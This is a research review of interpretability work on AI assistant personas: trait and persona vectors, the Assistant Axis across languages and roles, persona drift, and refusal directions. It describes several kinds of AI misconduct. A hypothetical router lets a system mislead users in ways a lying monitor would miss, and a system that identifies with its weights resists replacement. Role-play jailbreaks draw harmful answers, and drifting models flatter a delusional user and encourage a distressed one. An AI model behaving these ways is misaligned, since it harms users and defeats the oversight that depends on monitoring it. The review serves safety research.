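They also cite features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm that are strongly active on text in which people show those traits. Injecting one of these features makes the Assistant show the trait too. The persona vector for evil breaks down into features for subjects such as psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, which are active on pre-training text about those subjects. Features for nonhuman characters, including chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa and computer-controlled characters in video games, are also often active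 while the Assistant is talking.

*Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that probes reading emotion from the activations were as accurate in base models as in instruction-tuned ones, although post-training had rearranged the geometry. The paper presents this as direct support for the persona selection model. The support is rather weak, because almost any theory in which networks learn about people from text would predict the same result.

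Marks and colleagues themselves raise the more general worry that features left over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than features learned afterwards, in which case researchers will mostly find the reused ones. New features made up less than 1% of the dictionary that Minder and colleagues trained on a base and a chat model, but their number is a poor guide to their importance. The most chat-specific features closed about half of the gap between the two models early in a reply, where one would expect the network to determine who is speaking.

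### The Assistant Axis in base models

Lu and colleagues ran two tests on base models. In one, they ran the base version of Gemma on replies that the chat version had written in its various roles, and found that the components were nearly identical before and after post-training.

However, the base model only read these replies. Two networks might well represent the difference between a bard's prose and an analyst's report in the same way when reading, even if they generate text differently. This test therefore can't show that the base model uses the same components to produce a character.

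In the other test, which was about writing, the researchers added the Assistant Axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B to the activations of the base versions. Base models don't answer questions reliably, so the researchers had them complete openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", with 400 completions for each combination of opening and steering strength.

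Steering towards the Assistant end made both models describe supportive professional work, such as a therapist's or consultant's, more often and a religious or spiritual purpose less often. The speakers also called themselves friendly, kind or helpful more often. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and curious.

Marks and colleagues describe this as the same axis existing before post-training. The experiment shows slightly less, since the researchers took the axis from the chat model and applied it to the base model. It does show that the direction already represented a certain kind of helpful human in the base model. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis acquired other associations, such as being an AI, during post-training.

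If this view is right, the single direction in the chat model combines an older part of the character, the helpful professional, with a newer one, the belief that it is an AI. A model might then lose that belief and still act as a helpful professional. Alex Carter, the debugger persona that Qwen produced under steering, seems to be an example.

### When trait directions form

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) tried to find when trait directions appear during training. They mainly studied OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published copies of the network from throughout pre-training. They used 17 of these checkpoints and looked at four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor.

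They had to adapt the usual method because base models don't follow system prompts. They described a person called Alex who means to cause harm, instead of telling the network to be evil, and had the network continue a scene in which Alex finds a neighbour's wallet. They then computed each vector in the usual way and used it to steer the checkpoint it came from.

Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training. The directions may have formed earlier, but the network couldn't yet write coherently enough for the method to work. Steering towards evil reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while steering towards humour barely worked even at the end of pre-training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest this is because evil is common online and simple to express, whereas humour takes more skill with language.

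Vectors from these early checkpoints also steered the finished chat model, as the simulator view predicts. OLMo-3's post-training had three stages: fine-tuning on example conversations, training on preferences between pairs of replies, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Steering towards evil and sycophancy became less effective mainly at the preference stage, and reinforcement learning made little further difference. The researchers conclude that post-training changes how strongly a trait is expressed but leaves its direction in place.

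"The same direction" overstates the similarity, though. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pre-training, an angle of more than 70 degrees, so an early vector shares only about 9% of its squared length with the later one. Perhaps this small shared part produces the whole steering effect, or perhaps many quite different directions can bring out the same trait, which would fit a distributed account better. Researchers could test this by splitting an early vector into the shared part and the rest, then steering with each at equal length.

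A second model, Apertus-8B, gave similar results overall, with usable vectors at its earliest available checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pre-training. But evil vectors from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on its chat version.

The study also found evidence that the model uses some of the same machinery for different kinds of text. The researchers extracted evil vectors separately from descriptions of a person, dialogues and narrated stories, then tested each vector on all three. The vector from stories raised the evil score in dialogues by 25.5 points, while the vector from dialogues raised it by 18.8. A direction learned from story characters therefore works at least as well on a speaker in a conversation as one learned from dialogues. This makes it less likely that story characters and conversational ones are separate systems from the start. Any separation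 in chat models may come from post-training or from differences between the tasks.

These results concern single traits in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They support the claim that post-training reuses what a model learned in pretraining, but they leave open whether the combination of traits that makes up the Assistant existed in any form beforehand.

### The Assistant's preferences in other people's words

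If a chat model were still purely a simulator, the Assistant's preferences should affect only what the Assistant says. Marks and colleagues checked this by having Claude models continue text outside the Assistant's turns.

Sometimes the Assistant did not appear. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual dialogue format, it treated the request as a line in a programming notebook and wrote the file's technical settings next, as a base model might.

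A test with a coin flip gave a different result. In the text, a user tells the model that the flip will decide its task. If the coin lands heads, the model will calculate the chance of rolling a seven with two dice. If it lands tails, the model will help poison a city's water supply. The text ends just before the user reports the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, which varied the tasks and swapped heads and tails, it gave a higher probability to the result that led to the task it preferred. The base model usually gave about 50% to each result.

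The words are the user's, and the Assistant's preferences can't affect a fair coin, so post-training did more than choose a character for the Assistant's turns. Marks and colleagues offer three explanations. The network itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, it may have learned to predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would like, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to every character the network writes.

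Leakage would fit the pointer picture most easily, because it would mean that the assistant character stays partly selected while someone else is speaking. In an open model, researchers could measure the projection on the Assistant Axis during the user's turn, ablate it, and check whether the coin becomes fair again. If the preference remained, it would have to come from something other than that direction.

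### Goals that belong to no character

The most serious doubt about the persona selection model is whether the Assistant accounts for all of the system's goals. Marks and colleagues describe a range of positions. In the "masked shoggoth" view at one end, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only while that serves those goals. At the other end, the network is like an operating system that runs the characters and has no goals of its own.

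The "router", a simple mechanism that chooses which character speaks, falls between these. Marks and colleagues show how this alone could produce deception. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn a version of Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know about them, so no character lies, but the system as a whole still misleads the user.

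A monitor that looks for a direction associated with lying would probably miss this. Monitoring the Assistant Axis might miss it too, since Alice and Bob could be equally helpful, plain-spoken and open about being AIs.

Heavy reinforcement learning makes it more plausible that a model has goals that don't belong to any character it simulates. Networks that start from random weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without any human examples, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't require a persona. Marks and colleagues reply that a chat model can already simulate people who pursue goals before reinforcement learning begins, and that adapting this ability should be easier than building a new one, especially when developers reward behaviour that a helpful person would show.

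The reply becomes weaker as training moves away from conversation, for example to running many factories at once from sensor readings. It also depends on post-training mostly drawing out existing abilities, and the evidence for that is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. The small effect of reinforcement learning on OLMo-3's trait vectors doesn't rule out a new source of goals, which need not show up as evil or rudeness.

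Observers disagree about the trend so far. Marks and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that the persona selection model had not become a worse guide during 2025, although post-training had grown substantially. Two months later, in *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, nostalgebraist reported that assistants' characters seemed to be getting less coherent as models became more capable. Both claims are impressions, but a developer could measure the trend by taking checkpoints from a long run of reinforcement learning and tracking how much of the model's behaviour the trait directions from pre-training still control.

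### A character that reads its own record

The word "selection" suggests a fixed set of characters, which may not accurately describe a system that can reflect on itself. People also infer who they are, partly from what they have done, and we don't usually describe this as choosing from a list of personalities they have read about. An AI system with access to its past conversations has similar evidence, and it can notice when a borrowed self-description doesn't fit.

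Human self-descriptions often fit AI systems badly. An AI system might identify with its weights, the character, a single conversation or a whole family of models, and few characters in its training text faced that choice. The choice can affect behaviour, because a system that identifies with its weights has a reason to resist their replacement, while one that identifies with a line of models might see it as growing older.

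Defenders of the persona selection model can account for some of this. They accept that post-training can refine a character and that the available characters include AI systems. That set grows as text about earlier assistants enters the training data, and defenders can treat a record of past behaviour as more evidence about which character is speaking. This reading fits an experiment in which Beckmann and Butlin edited the stored activations of a model's past replies, and the model then stopped calling itself a ghost in the machine. But the theory rules out less as the term "persona" expands to include whatever the system works out about itself.

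The two accounts differ on one point that researchers could test. If a self-model is more than a simulated character, the network should treat evidence about itself differently from the same evidence about someone else. Researchers could show a model a transcript of an assistant behaving badly, labelled in half the cases as its own earlier conversation and in the other half as another system's, and compare how far its activations move along the trait directions and whether its behaviour changes. A difference would not by itself refute the persona selection model, because under that model evidence about the Assistant should also count for more than evidence about a stranger. To separate the accounts, researchers would have to repeat the test with the model playing an invented character and reading that character's record. If the effect were just as large, the model's response to its own record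 would look like ordinary simulation.

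## Whether the direction stays the same across languages and roles

If the Assistant is one direction, researchers should extract the same direction whether the model is speaking Spanish or Swahili. The match won't be perfect, because each extraction uses a limited sample of replies, but directions from two languages should agree about as well as two directions from the same language. Likewise, a trait such as assertiveness should have the same direction whether the model speaks as the Assistant or as a pirate. A character made of several parts could fail these tests, because the mixture of parts might change with the language or the role.

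### One axis per language

In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris repeated Lu and colleagues' extraction of the Assistant Axis separately in each of 31 languages. A chat model translated 30 roles and 50 questions into every language, and Qwen 3 32B gave the replies.

The axes for the other 30 languages had an average cosine of 0.743 with the English axis, ranging from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Two English runs had a cosine of 0.969 with each other, while two Swahili runs had a cosine of only 0.886. If English and Swahili shared one true direction, that noise would lower the cosine between their estimated axes only to about $\sqrt{0.969 \times 0.886} \approx 0.93$, so it is far too small to explain the 0.378.

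Languages with more text on the web had axes closer to the English one. A language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, had a correlation of 0.774 with the cosine between its axis and the English one. Languages with a larger share also had longer axes (a correlation of 0.904), which means that default replies differed more from played roles.

| Share of web pages | Languages (besides English) | Mean cosine with English axis | Replies fully in role |
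|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1% | 11 | 0.846 | 82% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 0.777 | 68% |
| Under 0.1% | 9 | 0.577 | 38% |

The smaller number of in-role replies in rarer languages (last column) doesn't seem to explain the trend. The axis uses only replies that are fully in role, and the rarest languages have less than half as many, but the correlations barely changed when Yoo and colleagues used every reply. Similarity of vocabulary to English didn't explain the trend either. The way the model splits text into tokens explained some of it, because it cuts words in rare languages into more pieces, but web share still mattered after they allowed for this. The trend also appeared in Gemma 2 27B (0.834) and, more weakly, in Llama 3.3 70B (0.482). No native speakers checked the translations, so poor translation may account for some of the gap in the rarer languages.

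### A different direction or a weaker signal?

Two axes can have a low cosine even if the Assistant has exactly the same direction in both languages. Suppose each axis is the sum of a shared Assistant part and a part specific to the language, such as its conventions for writing in character, and that all these parts are at right angles. In English, the shared part has length 20 and the specific part has length 5. In a rarer language, the model plays roles less convincingly, so the shared part shrinks to 5 while the specific part stays at 5. The cosine between the two axes is then

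$$\frac{20 \times 5}{\sqrt{20^2+5^2}\,\sqrt{5^2+5^2}} \approx 0.69$$

Repeating the extraction would not reveal the problem, because the specific part is the same every time. The shorter axes in rarer languages fit this explanation.

Something similar seems to happen with refusal. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that a refusal direction extracted from one language transferred very well to others. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and concluded that universality is "graded rather than binary". In Bashkir and Tajik, the model rarely refused harmful requests, and directions extracted from those languages had almost no effect, even in the same language. The English direction still had a substantial effect in both. Extraction from a language can therefore miss a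 direction that the model uses in that language.

A weak signal can't explain the Chinese result, though. The Chinese axis was the longest of all 31, at 28.25 compared with 23.17 for English, yet its cosine with the English axis was only 0.621. Yoo and colleagues suggest that Qwen's Chinese Assistant includes an element of rule-following, since Qwen models refuse or give false answers on politically sensitive topics in Chinese. They support this with results from the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words a direction inclines a model to say. The word "adherence" ranked high for the Chinese axis, but two sexual terms ranked above it, so this is weak evidence.

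The lens showed similar content in the other 30 languages. When the researchers rebuilt each axis from word directions, the first word chosen was "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 languages and "activities", "actions" or "subsidies" in the other four. At the role-playing end, the Chinese word for "eternal" ranked in the top ten in 27 of the 31 languages.

The cosines also give a rough idea of how much the languages share. Leaving out English and Chinese, the remaining 29 axes had an average cosine of 0.785 with each other. If their specific parts are unrelated, a shared direction makes up about 79% of the squared length of a typical axis. For Chinese, which had an average cosine of 0.509 with those 29, the same calculation gives about a third. English is not at the centre of the group either. Its average cosine with the 29 works out at about 0.75, so they resemble each other slightly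 more than they resemble English. (Close relatives such as Hindi and Marathi may inflate the figure for the group.)

Other concepts may vary less across languages. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports cosines between about 0.94 and 0.997 for sentiment, even for Javanese. These figures compare each language with a pooled multilingual vector rather than with English, which raises the cosines. Five vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.74 would each have a cosine of 0.89 with their average. Sentiment is probably still more consistent across languages than the Assistant direction, but by less than the difference in the raw cosines.

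### What the difference does to behaviour

Yoo and colleagues also compared how well the axes steer Qwen. They gave it 315 harmful requests in nine languages, inside a role-play jailbreak, and steered it along the language's own axis, the English axis or a random direction. Without steering, Qwen gave clear harmful help 51.1% of the time. Strong steering towards the Assistant cut this to 22.9%, and the language's own axis and the English axis worked about equally well. Steering away from the Assistant along the language's own axis produced 2.1 percentage points more harmful help than along the English one.

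The 2.1-point difference is small for directions that can be more than 45 degrees apart. The most likely explanation is that the part they share produces most of the effect. The early trait vectors of Moskvoretskii and colleagues are a more extreme case, since they steered the finished model despite pointing well away from the later ones. But the 2.1 points look less negligible next to the effect of steering away from the Assistant, which raised harmful help only to 57.7% at the strongest setting. The language-specific part may matter somewhat, and the best evidence for a shared part is the large and similar effect of steering towards the Assistant.

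The English axis worked much less well for reading the character in other languages than for steering it. Activation capping, a safety method that keeps the projection on the axis above a floor, uses a floor calibrated on English replies. Yoo and colleagues projected the average default reply in each language onto the English axis at the layers where capping operates. Only English was above the floor, and the rarest of the 30 other languages were generally the furthest below it. A cap set for English would therefore alter ordinary replies in all the other languages.

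Switching language changes the activations in many ways, and any change that has a component along the axis moves the projection, even if the character stays the same. A lower projection in Dutch therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model is less of an assistant in Dutch. The same projection can correspond to different degrees of assistant character in different languages.

### The same trait in another character

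Researchers usually extract trait vectors while the model speaks as the Assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, presented at an ICML 2026 workshop, instead re-extracts them while the model plays other characters. The vector for a trait such as assertiveness changed with the character, and these changes were consistent across traits and characters. They also accompanied differences in how the vectors steered the model and how well probes worked. The paper warns that probes and steering vectors may work less well as a model moves away from the Assistant, which is when a developer would most need them.

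A trait vector should change somewhat from one character to another even if the trait itself has one direction. An assertive judge issues rulings and an assertive toddler stamps a foot, so the difference between assertive and unassertive replies will include different words and actions for each. The consistency of the change is more interesting, because if a character changes every trait vector in a similar way, a developer might be able to measure the change on one vector and correct the others for it.

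The opposite of the Assistant also depends on what it is compared with. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a model reflect on the same conversations from the user's side and from the assistant's, and used the difference between the two as a direction. Steering towards the user made messages shorter and more casual. The direction pointed only modestly away from most of 20 assistant-like traits, such as *cooperative* and *rational*, so it seems to capture something other than the lack of those traits.

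### What the speaker wants

In some cases, one direction keeps working when the character changes, but what it represents depends on the character. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found this for preferences in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. With Gemma 3 27B speaking as the Assistant throughout, they repeatedly offered it two tasks and recorded which one it chose. They used these choices to score how much the model preferred each task, then trained a linear probe to predict the scores from its activations.

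The researchers then read the same probe while the model fulfilled 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones on matching topics. Harmful tasks scored 4.52 points lower than harmless ones when the model was the Assistant, but 1.15 points higher when it played Damien Kross, a character who enjoys cruelty. A probe trained on the output of a separate text-encoding model did not show this reversal, so the wording of the conversation probably doesn't fully explain it. The direction seems to represent how good a task is from the current speaker's point of view.

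Steering experiments support this reading. When Gilg and colleagues added the direction at one task's tokens and subtracted it at the other's, the model chose the first task about 95% of the time, averaged over six characters, compared with about 5% under the opposite steering. They could also make the cruel character choose a harmless task, so the direction does more than strengthen obedience to the role instruction. In open-ended replies, the same steering appeared to make the cruel character crueller but had no measurable effect on how evil the Assistant was.

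The direction is only partly shared across characters. The researchers trained a separate probe for each of seven characters, including the Assistant, and the average cosine between probes was 0.09. That figure alone means little for directions found by regression. A probe's predictions for a new character are stronger evidence, because they usually leaned towards the preferences of the character it was trained on. Training on four characters instead of one, with the same number of tasks, raised the average correlation with a new character's preferences from 0.49 to 0.71. We would expect this if each probe combines a shared part with a part specific to its character, since the specific parts would tend to average out.

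The predictions resembled a mathematician character's preferences at least as much as the Assistant's. This is weak evidence against the idea that every role is the Assistant with something added, although a role might keep the Assistant's habits, as Danilov and colleagues found, without keeping its preferences.

The results were weaker in a larger model, Qwen 3.5 122B. The gap between harmful and harmless tasks shrank under the cruel character but did not reverse, and steering with the probe did not control the model's choices. A probe trained on the model's Assistant character also did not predict the preferences of a version fine-tuned to be sadistic.

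### What the speaker would say is true

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a similar dependence for truth. They fitted a direction that separated correct from incorrect yes-or-no answers in Gemma 3 27B. To keep it from tracking merely what the model was supposed to say, they included examples in which a user declares it "opposite day" and asks for wrong answers. They then measured, for a set of questions $q$ with a true answer $a^+$ and a false answer $a^-$,

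$$\text{margin} = \sum_q \left[\phi(q,a^+) - \phi(q,a^-)\right]$$

where $\phi$ is the reading along the direction. A positive margin means that the true answers look truer to the probe.

The researchers gave the model a prewritten conversation in which an assistant comes to describe itself as conscious. The margin stayed positive for general science questions but turned negative for questions about the model's consciousness. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the margin changed sign each time the model switched sides. It changed far less when the model wrote a science-fiction story on the topic. This suggests that the speaker's role matters more than the subject. The effect was slightly weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4-billion one, so results from small models may understate it.

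Steering can reverse too. At different points in some conversations, Lampinen and colleagues got opposite changes in behaviour from the same intervention.

Other evidence suggests that roles usually don't change a model's representation of truth. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures, such as Darwin, who held beliefs now known to be false. One such belief is that light travels through a substance called the aether. The model took on the characters' identities every time it was asked, but their false beliefs still registered mostly as false. These beliefs registered as slightly less false than other false claims on the same topics that the figures would have rejected.

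The two results may be compatible. Lampinen and colleagues tested claims that were discussed in the conversation, whereas an instruction to be Darwin need not mention the aether. A model might track what has been said without working out everything its character would believe. The studies also used different models and probes. Researchers could test which difference matters by having the Darwin character argue for the aether over several turns and then repeating the measurement.

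### Does the space have to be curved?

One possible explanation for the changing directions is that the model's characters lie on a curved surface. The direction of travel around a circle changes from point to point. At two points 42 degrees apart, the directions have a cosine of 0.74, which is about the average match between another language's axis and the English one. If the characters do lie on a curved surface, there would be a direction towards the Assistant at every point, but it would vary with location.

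The flips in preference and truth don't require the direction itself to change. Let $f$ be 1 for a true claim and −1 for a false one, and let $s$ be 1 if the current speaker would tell the truth on that topic and −1 if the speaker would deny it. A network could compute the product $s \times f$ and write it along one fixed direction, and only that direction's relation to the truth would depend on the speaker. A researcher who studied only the default Assistant, for whom $s$ is nearly always 1, would naturally call it a truth direction.

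For languages, a shared direction plus language-specific parts is also the simpler explanation, because the English axis steers other languages nearly as well as their own axes do. If there is a shared direction, an axis averaged over many languages should work well in all of them, just as training the preference probe on several characters improved it. If the space is strongly curved, the average should do worse than each language's own axis. Steering with an average of the 31 axes would test this with little extra work, and Chinese would be the hardest case.

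## What role-play jailbreaks and drifting conversations show

If one number measures how fully a model is being the Assistant, it should fall when the model slips out of character, and larger falls should accompany worse behaviour. Role-play jailbreaks, which deliberately push a model out of character, test both predictions, as do long conversations in which a model drifts out of character without being asked to.

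### Harmful answers in character

Lu and colleagues gave their three models 1,100 combinations of a role and a harmful question, covering 44 kinds of harm. Depending on the model, 65.3% to 88.5% of the answers were harmful, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the models received only the questions. A judge model scored the answers, and its scores matched a human's on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

Steering towards the Assistant end made harmful answers much rarer, but refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. More often, the model still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. For example, when asked how to disrupt a company that damages the environment, it suggested reporting the company to regulators instead of attacking it.

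Steering away from the Assistant raised the rate of harmful answers only slightly, but the jailbreaks already worked most of the time, so there was little room for an increase. Steering away without a jailbreak would be more informative, because the rate starts near zero. If the Assistant end is what keeps a model harmless, this steering should make harmful answers common even though nobody has assigned the model a villainous role.

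In one case study, Qwen 3 32B played a dealer in illegal financial information. Its projection on the axis dropped when it took the role, fell again when the user asked about the character's past, and rose when the user asked for ordinary explanations. After enough of these ordinary requests, the projection returned to the Assistant's normal range. Qwen had complied with the earlier harmful requests, but it now refused the next one in half of the repeated runs. The projection and the behaviour moved together, but a projection in the normal range did not reliably mean that Qwen would refuse.

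### Conversations that drift

To study persona drift, Lu and colleagues had another model play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects: coding, writing, the user's emotional problems, and the nature of AI. They repeated the whole exercise with three different models as the user.

The projection stayed within the Assistant's usual range in coding and writing conversations. It fell much lower in therapy-like and philosophical ones, in all three models and with every simulated user. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept it high. It fell when users pressed the model to reflect on how it works or describe its experience, confided something painful, or asked for writing in a distinctive voice.

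In one drifting conversation, a user believed they had discovered a conscious AI, and Qwen called them a pioneer even after they mentioned that their family was worried. In another, Llama encouraged a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. Both models' projections had fallen by then, and replies improved when the researchers kept the projection above a minimum.

The researchers also fitted a linear model to predict the projection from the user's latest message alone, using vectors that represent the meaning of about 15,000 messages. The message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the projection of the next reply, but only 10% of the variance in how much the projection had changed since the previous reply.

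These figures may look inconsistent, but a simple model produces both. Suppose that the latest message accounts for 65% of the variance in position and the rest is independent noise. Let $r$ be the correlation between the effects of one message and the next. The share of the variance in the *change* that the latest message explains is then

$$R^2_{\text{change}} = \frac{0.65\,(1-r)^2}{1.3\,(1-r) + 0.7}$$

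This is about 0.33 if successive messages are unrelated and 0.10 if $r$ is 0.55, a plausible value for messages in the same conversation. The latest message can't explain the change well because the change also depends on the message before it. On this account, the projection may fall over a conversation mainly because the user's messages become more personal or more philosophical, and the model need not be gradually losing its character.

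The first figure could also partly reflect the subject of the conversation. The 15,000 messages came from all four subjects, and any measure of meaning separates a question about code from a confession. If coding replies score high and therapy-like replies score low, that alone would produce a good part of the 53% to 77%. Repeating the analysis within each subject would show how much the individual message matters.

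### Coding does not always hold the character

*ContextEcho*, a benchmark of long programming sessions, complicates the finding that coding keeps a model in character. It gave 23 models the text of a real session with 1,242 user turns, cut off at up to 12 different points, and then asked them unrelated questions, such as what their favourite programming language was. For comparison, it asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length. A judge scored from 0 to 3 how closely each answer kept to the usual assistant manner.

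In 17 of the 23 models, the score was at least 0.30 lower after the real session. For example, one model said after the filler that it had no preferences, but chose Python after the session. In a follow-up with 57 sessions, the shift was already present a tenth of the way through and did not grow, so "drift" may be the wrong word. Answers to direct questions about identity changed little. In an extension from September 2026, the score fell by 1.20 points in Claude Opus 5 and hardly fell in GPT-6.

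The measured effect depends on which judge is used. For Claude Sonnet 5, the main judge's scores fell by an average of 0.165 points over the 57 sessions, but results from five judge models did not even agree on whether the score rose or fell. The evidence that some models shift more than others is stronger, because the judges' rankings were largely the same.

Both studies can be right, because they measured different things. Lu and colleagues read the activations while the model answered questions about code, and those answers tend to be plain and professional whatever else has changed. *ContextEcho* changed the subject before measuring. A long session might therefore alter how a model talks about itself without showing up on the axis while the model is still writing code. The comparison with filler also shows that the latest message is not the only influence, since the final question was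 the same in both conditions.

### What carries the character between turns

Two small experiments by Beckmann and Butlin help explain how earlier text has this effect. Both used Qwen 3 32B and a conversation that gets the model to adopt the Aura character, which says it is conscious.

In the first experiment, Beckmann and Butlin kept the model's projection on the Assistant Axis above a floor while it wrote its replies, but not while it read the user's messages. The projection stayed near the Assistant end during the replies, but during the user's messages it was almost the same as in a run without the floor. They conclude that the axis represents the user during the user's turn, whichever character the model has been playing.

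The user's messages were identical in the two runs, so a more cautious reading is that the projection depends on the text the model is processing, whoever wrote it. Either way, a low projection during the user's turn doesn't mean the model has left its character. The result is also slight evidence against the idea that the Assistant stays partly selected while the user is speaking, which was one possible explanation for the biased coin flips in Claude's continuations.

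If the model's own position on the axis disappears while it reads, something has to restore it for the next reply. The second experiment suggests that the activations stored from its past replies do this. When Beckmann and Butlin edited those activations along the axis without changing the text of the conversation, Qwen stopped calling itself a ghost in the machine.

The edit changed more than the model's name for itself. A judge scored its answers to 12 more questions about experience, morality and safety, each asked ten times, from 0 (fully the Assistant) to 9 (fully Aura). The average fell from 5.5 to 2.1, even though the transcript still contained all the Aura-like replies. In this conversation, at least, the character persisted largely through something that an edit along the axis can change. The remaining 2.1 points might come from the words in the transcript or from directions the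 edit did not change, but an ordinary Assistant conversation might also score above zero on such questions.

### Equal distance, different harm

So the Assistant Axis tracks many departures from the Assistant. To test whether it also predicts harmful replies, Lu and colleagues combined 275 roles with 10 harmless questions, measured each reply's projection onto the axis, and then continued every conversation with each of 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply was from the Assistant along the axis, the more often the second reply was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52.

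Squaring these correlations shows that position accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variance in the harmful rate. Sampling noise can't explain much of the rest, because with 440 questions the standard error of each rate is at most about 2.4 percentage points. Replies near the Assistant end very rarely led to harm, while the amount of harm that followed replies far from it ranged from almost none to a great deal. A position near the Assistant end is therefore quite good evidence that a model is safe, but being far from that end is weak evidence that it is dangerous.

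The roles *angel* and *demon* lie at a similar distance from the Assistant, but the demon gives harmful answers more often. Any rule that predicts harm from this distance alone must make nearly the same prediction for both roles, however complicated the rule is. To predict the difference, the rule needs at least one more measurement, which could be the position along a second direction that separates kind characters from cruel ones.

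The extra information might not be in the first reply's activations, though. The instruction to be a demon was still in the conversation when the harmful question arrived, and a demon answering a harmless question might not have shown any malice yet. Researchers could check this by adding the first reply's projection on a persona vector for evil to the prediction. If that predicts harm much better than the axis alone, the first reply's activations already contained the extra information.

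Some evidence suggests that such a vector would help. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) examined a model fine-tuned to have an evil character. Successful jailbreaks that matched this character produced much higher projections on the evil vector than direct malicious requests that failed. But the projections were averaged over the replies, and only the successful jailbreaks produced harmful replies. The higher projections may therefore reflect the harmful content of those replies rather than the character that produced it. Projections measured just before the reply would be more convincing.

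### Refusal has its own geometry

Researchers have also debated whether a single direction controls refusal. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that one does. The direction is usually computed as the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing the direction makes a model refuse less, and adding it can make the model refuse harmless requests.

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) reports that, a year later, Wollschläger and colleagues identified several independent refusal directions. The two results are compatible, because a difference of means gives one direction no matter how many separate things produce refusal.

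Zhong and Li found that the refusal direction is nearly perpendicular to the Assistant Axis, which may explain why steering towards the Assistant produced harmless answers more often than refusals. The Assistant seems able to avoid harm either by declining or by answering as someone who wouldn't help cause it, and the axis mostly affects the second.

But refusal does depend on a different persona direction. Zhong and Li found a compliance direction by comparing instructions to be compliant and instructions not to be, then used it to steer both models towards compliance on 313 harmful requests. They also tried removing the direction, either in the layer where they had added it or two layers later.

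| Refusal rate (%) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 97.4 | 69.0 |
| Steering towards compliance | 1.6 | 31.9 |
| Same, direction removed in the same layer | 96.8 | 67.1 |
| Same, direction removed two layers later | 85.9 | 75.7 |
| Same, random direction removed two layers later | 1.6 | 32.3 |

The third row is weaker evidence than the fourth, because removing a direction in the same layer where it was just added mostly undoes the addition. In the fourth row, the network processes the change through two more layers before the removal. That result suggests that the push towards compliance still acts mainly through the same direction.

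Fewer refusals also don't necessarily mean more harmful help. In Llama, 42.2% of the steered replies got around the refusal, but 56.2% were incoherent or otherwise broken. A compliant model refuses less almost by definition, so the compliance direction might just be the refusal direction reversed. Its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.180 in Llama and −0.279 in Qwen. Zhong and Li take these values to rule out simple cancellation, but the cosine alone can't do that, because a large enough push along a direction with a cosine of −0.18 still subtracts a good deal of refusal. However, adding the refusal direction back in a later layer restored refusal to only 42.8% in Llama, so cancellation probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

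The compliance direction also has a small positive cosine with the Assistant Axis, 0.100 in Llama and 0.127 in Qwen. Adding it would therefore have moved the projection slightly towards the Assistant in the layer where the researchers added it, even though Llama's refusal rate fell from 97% to 2%. Someone who monitored only the axis in that layer would have missed the drop in refusals. These experiments used strong artificial steering, so they don't show that a real conversation can separate refusal from the projection as completely.

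### Recognising harm without refusing

Chowdhury and colleagues studied ordinary role-play jailbreaks in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The jailbreaks reduced refusal rates, which had ranged from 41.0% to 99.4% across models and benchmarks, to between 0% and 10.4%. The researchers wanted to know whether the models no longer detected that the requests were harmful, or detected it and answered anyway.

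They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and took the difference between the average activations. If $d_0$ is this difference without role-play and $d_1$ is the difference with it, then

$$\rho = \frac{d_1 \cdot d_0}{\|d_0\|^2}$$

measures how much of the original difference survives, with 1 meaning all of it and 0 none. When role-play overcame a refusal, $\rho$ was still 0.75 to 0.80 over the words of the request in late layers of the three models with enough data. At the tokens where the reply begins, it was only 0.09 to 0.14. When the model refused despite the role-play, it was 0.26 to 0.30 there.

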